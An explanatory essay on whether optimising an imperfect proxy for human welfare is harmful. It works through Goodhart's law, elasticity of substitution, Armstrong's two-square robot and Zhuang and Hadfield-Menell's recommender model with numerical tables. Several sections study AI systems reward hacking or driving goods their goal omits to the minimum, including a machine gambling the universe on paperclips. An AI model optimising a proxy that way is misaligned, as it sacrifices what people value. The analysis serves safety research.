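# Whether optimising an imperfect proxy for human welfare is harmful when human values are non-linear

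## Proxies, goods and the shape of value

A proxy is a simple measure that people or machines maximise in place of a goal that is hard to measure. Schools raise test scores because nobody can put a number on education as a whole. Doctors recommend step counts for health, and governments use gross domestic product as a stand-in for welfare. Every such measure leaves something out or weighs things wrongly. Writers in economics, philosophy and AI safety (the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm) disagree about what happens when someone optimises an imperfect measure aggressively. One view is that the harm depends on the shape of human values. On this view, a faulty proxy does little harm if the things people value simply add up, because more of one makes up for less of another, but people may lose nearly everything they value if those things do not add up.

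Suppose a school sets out to maximise its pupils' test scores. At first the scores rise because the teaching improves, and the pupils benefit in most respects. Later the school raises scores further by cutting music, free play and slow lessons whose results the tests don't measure, to make time for what they do. The pupils now know more of what the tests cover but have less of everything else. Whether they are worse off depends on how well the extra tested knowledge can substitute for what they lost.

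### True value, proxies and what resources allow

True value, written V, is how good a state of the world is by the full standard people care about. A good is anything V depends on, such as health, friendship or fun. The definition doesn't require anyone to be able to write V down, and people usually use a proxy because nobody can. It does assume that there are correct rates for trading one good against another, and one person's welfare against another's, though many philosophers doubt this. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, grants the assumption for the sake of argument, reasoning that proxies raise a problem even if the correct rates exist.

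Proxies go wrong in different ways. A subset proxy leaves out some of the goods, as test scores leave out friendship. A trade-off proxy counts every good but trades them off at the wrong rates. Neth's example is someone who knows that two things matter, has no idea how to weight them, and adds them up unweighted. Other proxies measure something that has no value in itself but tends to accompany something that does.

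The feasible set contains all the combinations of goods that resources allow, and each good has a lower bound, the least amount to which it can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, use these concepts to model an AI system with an incomplete goal, but they apply equally to a school or a ministry. The Pareto frontier consists of the feasible combinations in which no good can rise without another falling. A school with idle hours in its timetable lies inside the frontier, and it can raise test scores without taking anything from music. Once every hour has a use, the school can increase one good only by reducing another.

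*Constructing Goodhart* makes the same point with a nail factory. If the mould makes nails too big to be useful, a manager who cares only about the number of nails will shrink it to make more, which also improves their size. Number and size start to conflict once the easy improvements run out. The essay suggests that most real systems probably start from that point, because somebody has already been improving them.

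Optimisation pressure is how hard and how far someone pushes a proxy towards its maximum. Proxy failure occurs when V falls as the proxy rises.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of the problem comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". People now use the name "Goodhart's law" for the broader observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

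Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms behind it:

- Regressional: choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect measure also chooses for the error in the measure, so the pupil with the top mark probably knows a little less than the mark suggests.
- Extremal: pushing the measure to an extreme leads into conditions unlike the ordinary ones in which people saw it go along with the goal.
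- Causal: somebody acts on the measure, or on something connected with it, in a way that breaks the link to the goal, as when a teacher simply alters the grades.
- Adversarial: other people with aims of their own exploit the measure, as in the story from colonial India of residents who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

The four kinds of Goodhart failure tend to appear at different levels of optimisation pressure. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, put the regressional kind first, followed by the causal, extremal and adversarial kinds, and they warn against assuming that solving one kind solves them all.

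All four mechanisms concern the link between the measure and the goal, and breaking that link can do a little harm or a lot. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss a teacher who drills pupils in general test-taking skills. The drilling probably makes scores on two different tests track each other less closely, but that alone does not make the overall outcome worse than it would have been without the drilling. Judging how much harm a bad proxy does requires some account of the shape of V.

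### Ten hours and two goods

Suppose the school has ten free hours a week, and each hour produces one unit of either x, the knowledge that the tests measure, or y, everything else the pupils might get from school. Both have a lower bound of zero. The feasible set is then every pair (x, y) within those bounds with x + y ≤ 10, and the Pareto frontier is the line x + y = 10.

The proxy counts only x, so maximising it leads to (10, 0). A proxy that trades x off against y can give an equally extreme result. Maximising 2x + y also leads to (10, 0), since each hour moved from y to x gains two points and loses one.

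What (10, 0) is worth depends on V. Economists have a formula that covers a wide range of cases by changing a single number, r:

V = (½x^r + ½y^r)^(1/r)

The number r determines the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−r), which measures how easily one good replaces the other. The elasticity is the percentage by which the ratio of the two goods changes when the rate at which people would exchange them changes by one per cent. The lower the elasticity, the more a scarce good is worth in terms of a plentiful one. At (9, 1), for example, where the second good is scarce, one more unit of it is worth one unit of the first if r = 1, three if r = 0.5, and close to nine if r is close to zero.

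The balanced split (5, 5) is a convenient baseline because the formula gives 5 for every r. The two terms are equal, so their average is that same term, and the outer power undoes the inner one. At (10, 0), for any r above zero, the second term is zero and V is 10 × (½)^(1/r).

With r = 1 this is 10 × ½, or 5. With r = 0.5 the outer power is 2, so the half becomes a quarter and V is 2.5. With r = 0.25 the outer power is 4, so the half becomes a sixteenth and V is 0.625. As r approaches zero, the formula approaches the square root of xy, which is zero whenever either good is zero. As r approaches minus infinity, it approaches the smaller of x and y. Left and right shoes work this way, because extra shoes of one kind are useless without matching ones.

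| Form of V | r | Elasticity of substitution | V at (5, 5) | V at (9, 1) | V at (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | infinite | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Easy substitutes | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Harder substitutes | 0.25 | 1.33 | 5 | 3.48 | 0.625 |
| Square root of xy | approaches 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Smaller of x and y | falls without limit | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

So the same proxy and the same ten hours can give a result anywhere from harmless to worthless, depending on the elasticity. In this family, a world with none of the second good still has some value if the elasticity is above one, but at one or below it has no value, however much of the first good it contains.

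The linear case in the top row is a tie because the two goods have equal weight and take the same time to produce. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6 instead, V is 4 at (10, 0), 5 at the balanced split and 6 at (0, 10). Optimising a proxy can therefore still lower value when value is linear, but the loss is the same for each hour moved towards the lower-weighted good, here a fifth of a point.

If V is instead the square root of xy and the school starts at (2, 8), with little tested knowledge, V is 4. As the school moves hours into test preparation, V rises to 5 at the balanced split, then falls to 4 at (8, 2) and 3 at (9, 1). The final hour takes it from 3 to 0. Anyone who watched only the first three hours would conclude that test scores were an excellent guide to education. This case comes closest to the extremal mechanism, in which the measure and the goal rise together over the ordinary range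 and diverge beyond it.

The lower bound on the second good and the school's starting point can both soften the result without any change in V. If the law requires an hour a week of physical education, the second good cannot fall below 1, so the school stops at (9, 1) and V is 3 instead of 0. A school that starts at (2, 3), with five hours wasted, can spend all five on test preparation and reach (7, 3). V then rises in every row of the table, including the last, because the second good does not fall.

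### Diminishing returns and complementary goods

Diminishing returns and complementarity can each make value non-linear. Either can occur without the other, but writers on proxies sometimes conflate them. A good has diminishing returns when each further unit adds less value than the one before. Goods are complementary when they are poor substitutes, so that plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of another.

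Let V be the square root of x + y. The first hour the school uses adds 1 to V, the second about 0.41 and the tenth about 0.16, so returns diminish steeply. But the two goods are perfect substitutes. V is about 3.16 at both (10, 0) and (5, 5), so a school that maximises test scores loses no value.

Now let V be the product xy. With y held at 5, each extra unit of x adds 5, so returns do not diminish. But (10, 0) is worth nothing while (5, 5) is worth 25, and the harm in this case comes entirely from complementarity.

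The sum of the logarithms, ln x + ln y, has strongly diminishing returns in each good. Going from 1 to 2 adds about 0.69, while going from 9 to 10 adds about 0.11. But ln x + ln y equals ln(xy), and a logarithm rises whenever the number inside it rises, so the sum ranks states in the same order as the product xy. The square root of xy gives that order too. The product has no diminishing returns in either good when the other is held fixed, yet all three forms lead to the same choice between any two certain outcomes.

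Diminishing returns do change the order in a common case, where V is a sum with a separate term for each good. Diminishing returns in each term then favour a mixture. For example, √x + √y is about 4.47 at (5, 5) and 3.16 at (10, 0), and it ranks states just as the formula does with r = 0.5. People who argue that diminishing returns make proxies dangerous usually have a sum of this kind in mind. The argument does not carry over to a V in which diminishing returns apply only to the total.

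### Ranking and curvature

When outcomes are certain, only the ranking of states matters, because any rescaling of V that preserves the order leaves the best feasible state unchanged. The numerical size of a loss means little by itself. At (10, 0), the square root of xy is zero and the sum of the logarithms of x and y is minus infinity, but both measures rank that state at the bottom.

When outcomes are uncertain, the values of V matter as well as the order in which it ranks the outcomes. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of V over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the school can have (8, 2) for certain, or try a new timetable that has an even chance of ending at (5, 5) or (9, 1). All three forms of V rank (5, 5) first, (8, 2) second and (9, 1) last, but they differ on whether the new timetable is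 worth the risk.

| Form of V | (5, 5) | (9, 1) | Average of the gamble | (8, 2) for certain | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy | 25 | 9 | 17 | 16 | The gamble |
| Square root of xy | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| ln x + ln y | 3.22 | 2.20 | 2.71 | 2.77 | The certain split |

The difference lies in the curvature of V, which is how its values spread out or bunch together as things get better. The more V flattens towards the top, the more a bad outcome weighs against a good one. The sum of logarithms is an extreme case, because any chance of ending at (10, 0) gives a plan an expected value of minus infinity, and no possible success makes up for that. Under the product, such a chance can be worth taking at the right odds.

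The curvature of value thus determines whether failures do more harm than successes do good, while how people rank combinations of goods determines whether those goods are complementary. Evidence on one need not settle the other. People might regard friendship and fun as perfect substitutes and still strongly dislike gambling with the total, or they might insist on having both and not mind risk much.

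Neth sorts several conditions for harm from optimising a proxy by how much of V they rely on. One condition is that every best feasible state keeps at least one neglected good above its lower bound. This depends only on which states are best, not on how the rest are ranked. A stronger condition is that today's state is better than any feasible state in which a particular neglected good is at its minimum. This depends on how V orders the states, but not on how far apart their values are.

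The condition that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use depends on more than how V ranks outcomes. It still holds if we multiply V by a positive number or add a constant, which are the changes decision theorists normally allow. But it fails for any V that has a floor, meaning a limit to how bad things can get, so converting an unlimited scale to a limited one can break the condition without changing any ranking. A reader who doubts that value comes in exact amounts therefore has less reason to object to the other two conditions, which depend only on ranking.

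### Four positions

Writers disagree about how much of the danger comes from non-linear values. One view is that optimising a proxy is harmless if values are linear, and that people fear it because they sense that goods are complementary or that failures do more harm than successes do good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell hold a rival view, that a proxy that leaves goods out can do harm even if values are linear, because optimising it draws resources away from the goods it omits. More optimistic writers think most proxies work well enough, since whatever raises the measure usually helps with much else and few people push a measure to its limit. A fourth view is that if the gap between the proxy and true value is normally small but on rare occasions enormous, hard optimisation will find the enormous errors, and these will determine the outcome.

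## The case that proxies are harmless if values are linear

In *When Goodharting is optimal*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2019) argues that some behaviour that looks like a clear case of Goodhart's law is the best an agent can do. He thinks people expect disaster when a machine pushes one measure to its limit because they know things about their own values that they have left out of the problem, above all that those values are not linear.

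### A robot with two possible rewards

Each turn, Armstrong's robot can stay where it is or move one square left or right along a row of three squares. It has two candidate reward functions, which are rules for scoring what happens. The left reward gives one point for every turn in the left square, and the right reward gives one point for every turn in the right square. The correct one is called V. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to the left reward and 49.9% to the right, and it has no way to learn more.

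A turn in the left square is therefore worth 0.501 points in expectation, and a turn in the right square 0.499. These values are the same on every turn, so the robot goes left and stays there forever. It earns nothing under the reward for the right square, even though that reward is only a fifth of a percentage point less likely to be correct.

The table gives the scores over 100 turns, counted from the robot's arrival in its first square.

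| Plan | Points if left is correct | Points if right is correct | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay left | 100 | 0 | 50.1 |
| Stay right | 0 | 100 | 49.9 |
| Spend 50 turns left, cross once, stay right | 50 | 49 | 49.5 |
| Keep moving back and forth | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Armstrong compares staying left with moving back and forth, which wastes half the turns in the centre square. Crossing once is a much better compromise, because it wastes only one turn and scores within about half a point of the best plan. Staying left and crossing once have similar expected scores, but staying left earns either all the possible points or none, while crossing once earns about half of them whichever reward is correct.

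### Agreement before the facts, regret after them

Armstrong also claims that someone who cares only about the right reward would endorse the robot's policy if asked early enough. Suppose she knows that the robot will be unsure between her reward and one other. The two are mutually exclusive, meaning that each is zero whenever the other is not. She does not yet know which one the robot will think more likely, and each has an even chance.

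If the robot backs its favourite, she has an even chance of 100 points or none, an average of 50. If it starts with the favourite and crosses once, she gets 50 or 49, an average of 49.5. If it keeps moving back and forth, she gets 25. So she wants it to back the favourite, and someone who cares only about the left reward reasons the same way. Both endorse the policy *ex ante*, before they know the probabilities. When the probabilities turn out to be 50.1% and 49.9%, the first woman learns that she will get nothing, and she would now prefer any of the other plans in the table. This regret *ex post* doesn't mean her earlier reasoning was wrong, any more than losing a fair bet would.

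Armstrong points out that, beforehand, she would be just as happy for the robot to back the less likely candidate or pick one at random. Her agreement depends on her having an even chance of being on the winning side and caring only about the average number of points, not on the robot following the evidence. Her preference for the extreme policy is slight, and comes entirely from the turn that the compromise wastes. If crossing didn't use up a turn, she would be indifferent between an even chance of 100 points and a certain 50. Anyone who gained less from the second 50 points than from the first would take the certain 50.

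### What diminishing returns change

In Armstrong's second version, a robot that has spent n turns in a square receives 1/(log n + 1) for its next turn there, if that square's reward is the correct one. With natural logarithms, the reward for the next turn is 1 after one turn, 0.30 after ten, 0.18 after a hundred and 0.07 after a million. Armstrong also gives the experiment some chance of ending each turn. Otherwise the robot would have no best policy, because maximising its reward would take infinitely many turns on the left followed by infinitely many on the right.

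The best policy now visits both squares infinitely often, for any probabilities above zero. Suppose the robot settled on the left for good. Its payoff there would sink towards zero, because the logarithm grows without limit, and so would the total it could expect from all its remaining turns. The payoff on the right would stay the same, and reaching it would still take one turn in the centre. Eventually, a turn on the right would be worth more than all the remaining turns on the left, even after allowing for the chance that right is the wrong square. So settling on the left cannot be the best policy, and the same is true of settling on the right.

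Armstrong describes these returns as almost linear, but a slight curve is not enough by itself to stop the robot fixing on one square. The result also depends on the payoff eventually falling to zero. If the payoff levelled off at 0.9, a robot 95% sure of the left would always expect at least 0.855 points a turn there and at most 0.05 on the right, so it would never leave.

Visiting both squares infinitely often also doesn't guarantee a fair division of time. Ignoring the effect of crossing between squares, a robot with Armstrong's near-even odds would spend about 1,030 turns on the left and 1,000 on the right. But with odds of 90 to 10, a robot that had spent one turn on the right would spend about 3,000 turns on the left before its second turn on the right, and about 1.5 million before its third.

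Returns can also diminish all at once. A later post, *If I were a well-intentioned AI... II* (Armstrong, 2020), describes a machine that has learnt to run through a maze to a red door. It is then in a maze with a blue door and a red window, and its training does not settle whether the aim was to reach a door or something red. If the machine receives the reward only once, on arrival, it should visit both. If it receives the reward for every turn it spends there, it should choose the likelier of the two and stay beside it forever.

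### Twice the friendship and no fun

Armstrong concludes that if human values were linear, and a few other problems were solved, we would have nothing to fear from these extreme outcomes. We fear them, he argues, because our values are not linear. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not equivalent to an ideal one. A universe without people or anything like them is a failure, but on a linear scale it would simply be the zero point. He also gives a more precise version of the argument, about small changes repeated a million times. Elsewhere in the post, he more cautiously attributes only part of the fear to diminishing returns.

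The robot example differs from the case of friendship and fun because the robot is unsure which of two things matters, while people are fairly sure that friendship and fun both do. A probability of 0.499 and a weight of 0.499 enter the sum in the same way, but the results are very different. Suppose both squares count, with 0.499 points for a turn on the left and 0.501 for a turn on the right. A robot that has these weights backwards and stays left for 100 turns scores 49.9 when it could have scored 50.1. If only the right square counts, the same robot scores zero. Linear value makes the faulty proxy almost harmless in the first case, but only makes the robot's choice a reasonable bet in the second.

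Diminishing returns alone also don't explain why a universe without fun seems so bad. In the school example, when V was the sum of two square roots, doubling one good and giving up the other reduced V by less than a third. Giving up one good eliminates all of V only if the goods are complementary.

An earlier model by Armstrong, in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, shows the same difference. An agent has a budget of 1,000 to spread over 1,005 possible goods, and the level of each good is the square root of what the agent spends on it. The agent knows five goods that people care about. People also care about a hundred of the other 1,000, but the agent can't tell which hundred. Some of those 1,000 goods cost forty times as much as the others to raise to a given level.

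An agent that maximises only the five known goods spends 200 on each and nothing on the others. If it maximises the expected average of all the goods people care about, it spreads its budget more widely but leaves the expensive goods barely above zero, even though every good has diminishing returns. Armstrong then defines value as the lowest level among the goods people care about, which makes them perfect complements. When there are enough expensive goods that people almost certainly care about at least one, the agent now raises them along with the rest.

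### The conditions

Armstrong thinks we shouldn't unduly fear Goodhart's law if four conditions hold:

1. The machine maximises a probability-weighted mix of the candidate rewards, and not just the most likely candidate.
2. The true reward is among the candidates, and its probability is not marked down, for instance because it is complicated.
3. The candidates are on comparable scales.
4. If the true reward has diminishing returns, the machine takes them into account.

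The first condition makes no difference to the robot with two squares, because its candidates are mutually exclusive and equally easy to satisfy. But suppose there are three candidates with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and one plan satisfies only the first while another satisfies the other two. A machine that optimises for the most likely candidate has a 40% chance of doing what people want, compared with 60% for a machine that maximises the mix.

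Armstrong considers the second condition the hardest to secure. Methods for learning what people want tend to favour simple explanations, and human values are probably complicated, so the true reward is likely to start with a low probability. This removes the even chance that the *ex ante* agreement depended on. If the woman's reward is the most probable candidate only one time in ten, a robot that pursues only the most probable candidate gives her 10 points on average, while one that starts with that candidate and crosses once gives her about 49. Armstrong would prefer to raise the probability of the true reward. Failing that, he would force the machine to treat the candidates more evenly.

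If candidate rewards are not on comparable scales, one can dominate the mix merely because of its units. A 1% chance of a reward that gives 100 points a turn counts as much as a certain reward that gives one point a turn. The true reward might require people to lead flourishing lives, which is hard to achieve, while a rival requires only a high number in the variable that records flourishing lives. A machine that considers many candidates will find some that are easy to satisfy and not too unlikely, and it will put most of its effort into those. Armstrong says that rescaling the candidates removes this problem entirely, although every standard method of rescaling introduces small distortions.

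If the fourth condition fails, the robot treats non-linear rewards as linear and again stays in one square. Suppose the correct reward is the square root of the number of turns the robot spends in the rewarded square. Over 100 turns, staying left gives either 10 or nothing, an average of about 5, while crossing once, halfway through, gives about 7 whichever square is rewarded. By staying, the robot loses nearly 30% of the value it could have expected.

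Meeting this condition takes more than knowing that returns diminish somewhere. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong sorts goods into three classes. Some are valuable in a roughly linear way. Others, such as the existence of conscious minds, are necessary for the linear goods to have any value. Others, such as suffering, can do enormous harm if they go badly enough. A machine that doesn't know a good is necessary may sacrifice it for a small gain elsewhere and reduce V to zero. Misjudging how many goods in each class matter does much less damage. In reply to the 2019 post, one reader raised the further difficulty of how a machine could learn the exact rate at which returns diminish.

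The list of conditions also weakens Armstrong's explanation of the fear. In the 2020 post, Armstrong treats human fear of proxies as evidence that a machine could use. A machine that already maximises a mix can infer from people's fear of the result that the true reward has diminishing returns, that it has assigned the true reward too low a probability, or that the scales are wrong. Only the first concerns the shape of human values. People with linear values would still have good reason to fear a machine that assigned their values a low probability.

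### A bet on everything

A person with linear values must accept the robot's bet however much is at stake. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a 2019 reply to Armstrong's earlier posts, Abram Demski argues that a mix of candidate goals gives a machine only a weak incentive to hedge. The discussion below the post gives the example of a machine that assigns equal probability to two goals, filling the universe with paperclips and filling it with staples. If an object that served as both would be larger than either, the machine gambles by filling the universe with whichever is more efficient to make, and it makes none of the other.

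If a thousand robots each made an independent bet of this kind, about half would choose correctly and the total would be close to the expected figure. But if they all shared the same uncertainty about what people value, they would succeed or fail together, and the total would be far from the expected figure either way.

Some defenders of expected value accept this. *On expected utility, part 2* argues that it can be reasonable to choose an option that will predictably lose. In the discussion, one reader considers a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives, which saves ten people on average but nobody 99 times out of 100. The reader adds that in a real emergency it might be right to save one person for certain, because nobody could be sure that the chance was really 1%. The same doubt applies to the robot, whose policy would reverse if its estimate of 50.1% should have been 49.9%.

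Demski also points out that a candidate's probability sets the rate at which the machine trades it against the others, but doesn't guarantee it a share of the resources. A true reward with a probability below one half can end up with nothing if some plan scores well enough on the other candidates. Armstrong replies that this is correct only if the true reward is roughly linear in resources. If it falls steeply when some key thing is missing, the mix will fall too, so the machine will probably limit the loss.

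This reply is reasonable, but it is in tension with the idea that linear values make proxies safe, because it implies that a linear reward is the kind a machine is most likely to sacrifice completely. Armstrong's argument shows that no other policy would do better on average, given the robot's ignorance, but not that the outcome will be good, or even tolerable, by the standard that turns out to be correct.

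The argument assumes that the robot cannot learn which reward is correct, as Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, noted in reply to Armstrong. Shah added that a robot able to find out would almost always do worse if it settled on a proxy before doing so, and Armstrong agreed. Over 100 turns, a robot that knew the correct reward could earn 100 points, while one that guessed would earn 50.1 on average. A robot that could learn the answer should therefore be willing to spend almost half its turns finding out before it chooses.

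### The shape of the frontier

A commenter on the 2019 post, now listed as anonymous, proposed a simpler description based on the Pareto frontier of feasible plans, plotted by their scores on each candidate reward. A machine needs strong beliefs to choose an extreme policy if the frontier bulges outwards, but only moderate beliefs if it is straight or bends inwards. The commenter thought that real frontiers probably have stretches of both kinds, and that the outward ones will usually stop a machine from concentrating on a single objective.

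If we ignore the wasted turn, the plans of Armstrong's first robot lie on a straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 100), and the robot goes to one end at any probability other than exactly one half. If each reward is instead the square root of the number of turns spent in its square, the frontier is a quarter circle from (10, 0) to (0, 10). The robot then chooses a point near the middle, about (7.1, 7.1), at odds of 50.1 to 49.9, and reaches about (9.9, 1.1) only at odds of 90 to 10. A machine that overlooks diminishing returns therefore treats the frontier as flatter than it is.

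Armstrong objected only that the question of scales didn't fit the picture, because rescaling is meant to stop a 1% chance of a hundredfold reward from counting as a certainty. The reader replied that if every reward runs from 0 to 1, a difference in scale has the same effect as a change in the probabilities, and Armstrong liked this view. He also writes in his post that small errors have small effects when the frontier is rounded, as it may be when there are gains from trade between rewards, but can push the outcome to one end of the frontier when it is flat.

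The reader's version includes the shape of the frontier, which talk of linear values leaves out and which can curve outward for reasons unrelated to V. In the school with ten free hours, every hour produced one unit of something. If the tenth hour of test preparation teaches less than the first, the frontier between tested knowledge and everything else is curved, and a school with linear values may well choose a mixture. So whether a machine goes to extremes depends on what its resources can produce as well as on the shape of V.

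### Goods that no candidate mentions

All of these arguments assume that the truth is among the candidates. Demski doubts that it will be, because the world is far more complicated than any set of possibilities a machine can represent, and people may not have a single true reward function. Armstrong accepted that his approach needs this assumption. He hoped to satisfy it by defining human preferences as the result of a fixed procedure and considering a very large number of possibilities.

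His *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) explicitly concedes that the problem will always remain if the machine's goal misses some of the key variables. If the goal refers only to world GDP and human survival, no way of combining those two will make the machine take human happiness into account. Adding more candidate goals built from the same two quantities does not help, and neither does giving them diminishing returns.

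In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true score. They show that leaving terms out of the true reward usually does not produce an unhackable proxy. The omission can do harm even if V is a weighted sum, because the missing good counts towards V but every candidate gives it a weight of zero.

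## The case that leaving goods out is harmful even if values are linear

When a proxy gives a good no weight, anyone who maximises the proxy will give up any amount of that good for the smallest gain in a good the proxy counts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this trade-off to work out when people end up worse off than they started. They compare the problem to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and starved because his food did too. The model doesn't require non-linear values, and in its main example true value is a plain sum.

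### The model

A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each good. V and the cost of the state both rise whenever one good rises and the others stay the same. A state is feasible if its cost is within a fixed budget and no good is below its lower bound. A person who can't change the world herself gives a machine a subset proxy that rises with each good it counts. The machine then moves through feasible states, by any route, until the proxy is as high as possible.

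The assumption about costs matters most, because it means that every good always uses up something that could have gone to another. In the reviews published by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer thought that these assumptions of steady increase were "doing a lot of work" and that a hasty reader might miss how much depended on them. Another called it unjustified to assume that more of each good is always better.

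### Why every omitted good falls to its lower bound

Suppose the machine settles in a state where some omitted good, such as a community's well-being, is above its lower bound. Lowering that good slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy, which doesn't include it. Those resources could then be used to slightly increase a good that the proxy does include. The new state would be within the resource limit and score higher on the proxy, so the machine had not reached the proxy's maximum after all. The same argument applies to each omitted good, so if the machine settles anywhere, all of them must be at their lower bounds.

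The proof does not use V, so the result holds whether goods are perfect substitutes or perfect complements. Neth points out that the result also covers proxies that measure something of no value. If V depends only on x, the proxy depends only on y, and both x and y use up resources, then maximising y drives x to its lower bound, even if x and y were previously correlated. He thinks this helps to explain why correlations break down when people optimise hard for one of the correlated variables.

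Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and add that the final state may not be bad. The omitted goods might matter little or have high lower bounds. The proof also fails if lowering an omitted good frees no resources, which can happen when goods move together.

### A recommender with four goods

Their example is a company that ranks posts for its users. V is the sum of four goods: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put revenue and quality into the proxy and leave out the other two.

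Because of the squaring, each added unit of a good uses more of the budget than the last. Raising a good from 0 to 1 uses one unit of the budget, while raising it from 9 to 10 uses nineteen. If no good can fall below zero, the best state has all four goods at 5, for a total of 20. Maximising the proxy sends diversity and well-being to zero and splits the budget equally between revenue and quality. Each reaches the square root of 50, about 7.07, for a total of about 14.1.

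In the example, the company starts with a chronological or random ranking, under which diversity and well-being are high. Suppose diversity and well-being start at 7 each and revenue and quality at 1 each, which uses the whole budget. If the system keeps using the whole budget and keeps the two goods in each pair equal, V changes as follows.

| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | V |
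|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the system moves resources from plentiful goods, where they do little, to scarce ones, but by the end it is moving them from scarce goods to plentiful ones. The last step raises the proxy by only 0.14 and removes two points of diversity and well-being. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's plots of their own version, V ends below its starting level whichever two goods the designers choose.

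### How much a subset proxy keeps

The same calculation works for any number of equally valuable goods. With the sum of squares limited to 100, the best total for n goods is 10√n. Optimising a proxy that counts only J of them, weighted equally, gives a total of 10√J, which is √(J/n) of the best. If there are 100 goods, a proxy that counts one of them leads to a tenth of the best total, and one that counts 25 leads to half.

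If the budget instead limits the plain sum of the goods, as the ten hours did in the school example, no proxy does harm. V is the same sum in both cases, so the harm comes from the curved feasible set, not from curved values. Armstrong's conclusion that proxies would be harmless if values were linear therefore needs an assumption about what resources can produce.

The table shows the share of the best feasible V that optimising a proxy achieves when there are a hundred goods. In the last column, V is the level of the scarcest good, so the goods are perfect complements.

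| Goods the proxy counts | Linear V, plain sum limited | Linear V, squares limited | Linear V, fourth powers limited | Complementary V, squares limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 3% | 0% |
| 25 | 100% | 50% | 35% | 0% |
| 81 | 100% | 90% | 85% | 0% |
| 99 | 100% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 0% |

The loss is larger with fourth powers because the goods compete less. An equal split gives each good about 32% of the most it could reach alone, compared with 10% under squares and 1% under a plain sum. People could have had a fair amount of every good, but optimising the proxy gives up most of that to raise a few goods slightly.

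The bottom row supports Armstrong's view. If values are linear and goods cannot fall below zero, a designer who forgets one good in a hundred loses less than 1% of the best total. If goods are perfect complements, the same oversight loses the entire total. The recommender example shows that a proxy can be harmful even if values are linear, but whether a nearly complete proxy is good enough still depends on the shape of human values.

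A subset proxy gives the omitted goods no weight, so its maximum is at the edge of the frontier however much the frontier bulges outwards. The anonymous commenter on Armstrong's post expected such bulges to stop machines from concentrating on a single objective, which is true when a machine's goal gives some weight to each objective.

### Curved costs and curved values

Rising resource requirements and diminishing returns are closely related. Suppose we measure each good in the recommender by the resources it uses, so that a good at level 7 counts as 49. The budget is then a plain sum, and V is a sum of square roots. The problem is the same in different units, but the curvature is now in V instead of the feasible set.

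Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell capture both effects by defining the sensitivity of a good as the change in V from a small change in the good, divided by the change in cost. In the recommender, the sensitivity of a good at level s is 1/(2s), which is 0.5 at level 1 and about 0.07 at level 7. Sensitivity falls as the good grows, even though V is linear. The reviewer who had complained about the hidden assumptions told Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell to make V linear throughout and the feasible set convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes. The reviewer wondered whether the general results might just be this simpler case in distorted units, but guessed this was not quite true.

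A defender of Armstrong could therefore say that "linear" should mean linear in resources, as Armstrong seems to mean in his reply to Demski. On that reading, the recommender is not a counterexample, because its values are not linear in resources. But then knowing what people value is not enough to tell whether a proxy is safe. Someone might always be willing to trade one unit of friendship for one unit of fun and still be worse off under a proxy that counts only friendship, because the hundredth hour spent on friendship produces less than the first hour spent on fun.

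### When the loss has no limit

The recommender keeps about 70% of the best total because its goods cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give an exact condition for unlimited losses. Ignoring the lower bounds, the set of states that are within the budget and have at least a given level of V must be compact, whatever that level is. Such a set is compact if it includes its edge and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Roughly, this means that a large enough change to the world in any direction either exceeds the budget or brings V below the given level.

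They prove that this condition holds exactly when every subset proxy is dangerous, meaning that for any omitted good and any level of V, however low, V will end at or below that level if the good's lower bound is low enough.

One half of the proof resembles the earlier argument. If the affordable states where V is at least some chosen level, say 3, form a compact set, then one of them has the highest proxy score in that set. Starting from that state, lowering an omitted good a little and spending the saving on a good that the proxy counts raises the proxy above anything a state worth 3 or more can achieve. The proxy's maximum must therefore be among the states worth less than 3. This requires a lower bound that is low enough to allow the reduction in the omitted good. The other half shows that if the set is not compact, somebody could design a subset proxy that a machine can push to its limit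 while V keeps returning to the chosen level or higher.

A linear V can meet the condition. In an example from Neth, V is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and the budget requires 2^x + 2^y to be at most 20. Each further unit of a good doubles the budget that good uses. Neither good can rise above about 4.32, so gains in one cannot make up for a very large fall in the other. If beauty cannot fall below zero, maximising happiness alone gives happiness of about 4.25 and beauty of 0. If beauty can fall to −10, happiness rises by only 0.07 more, while V drops to about −5.7.

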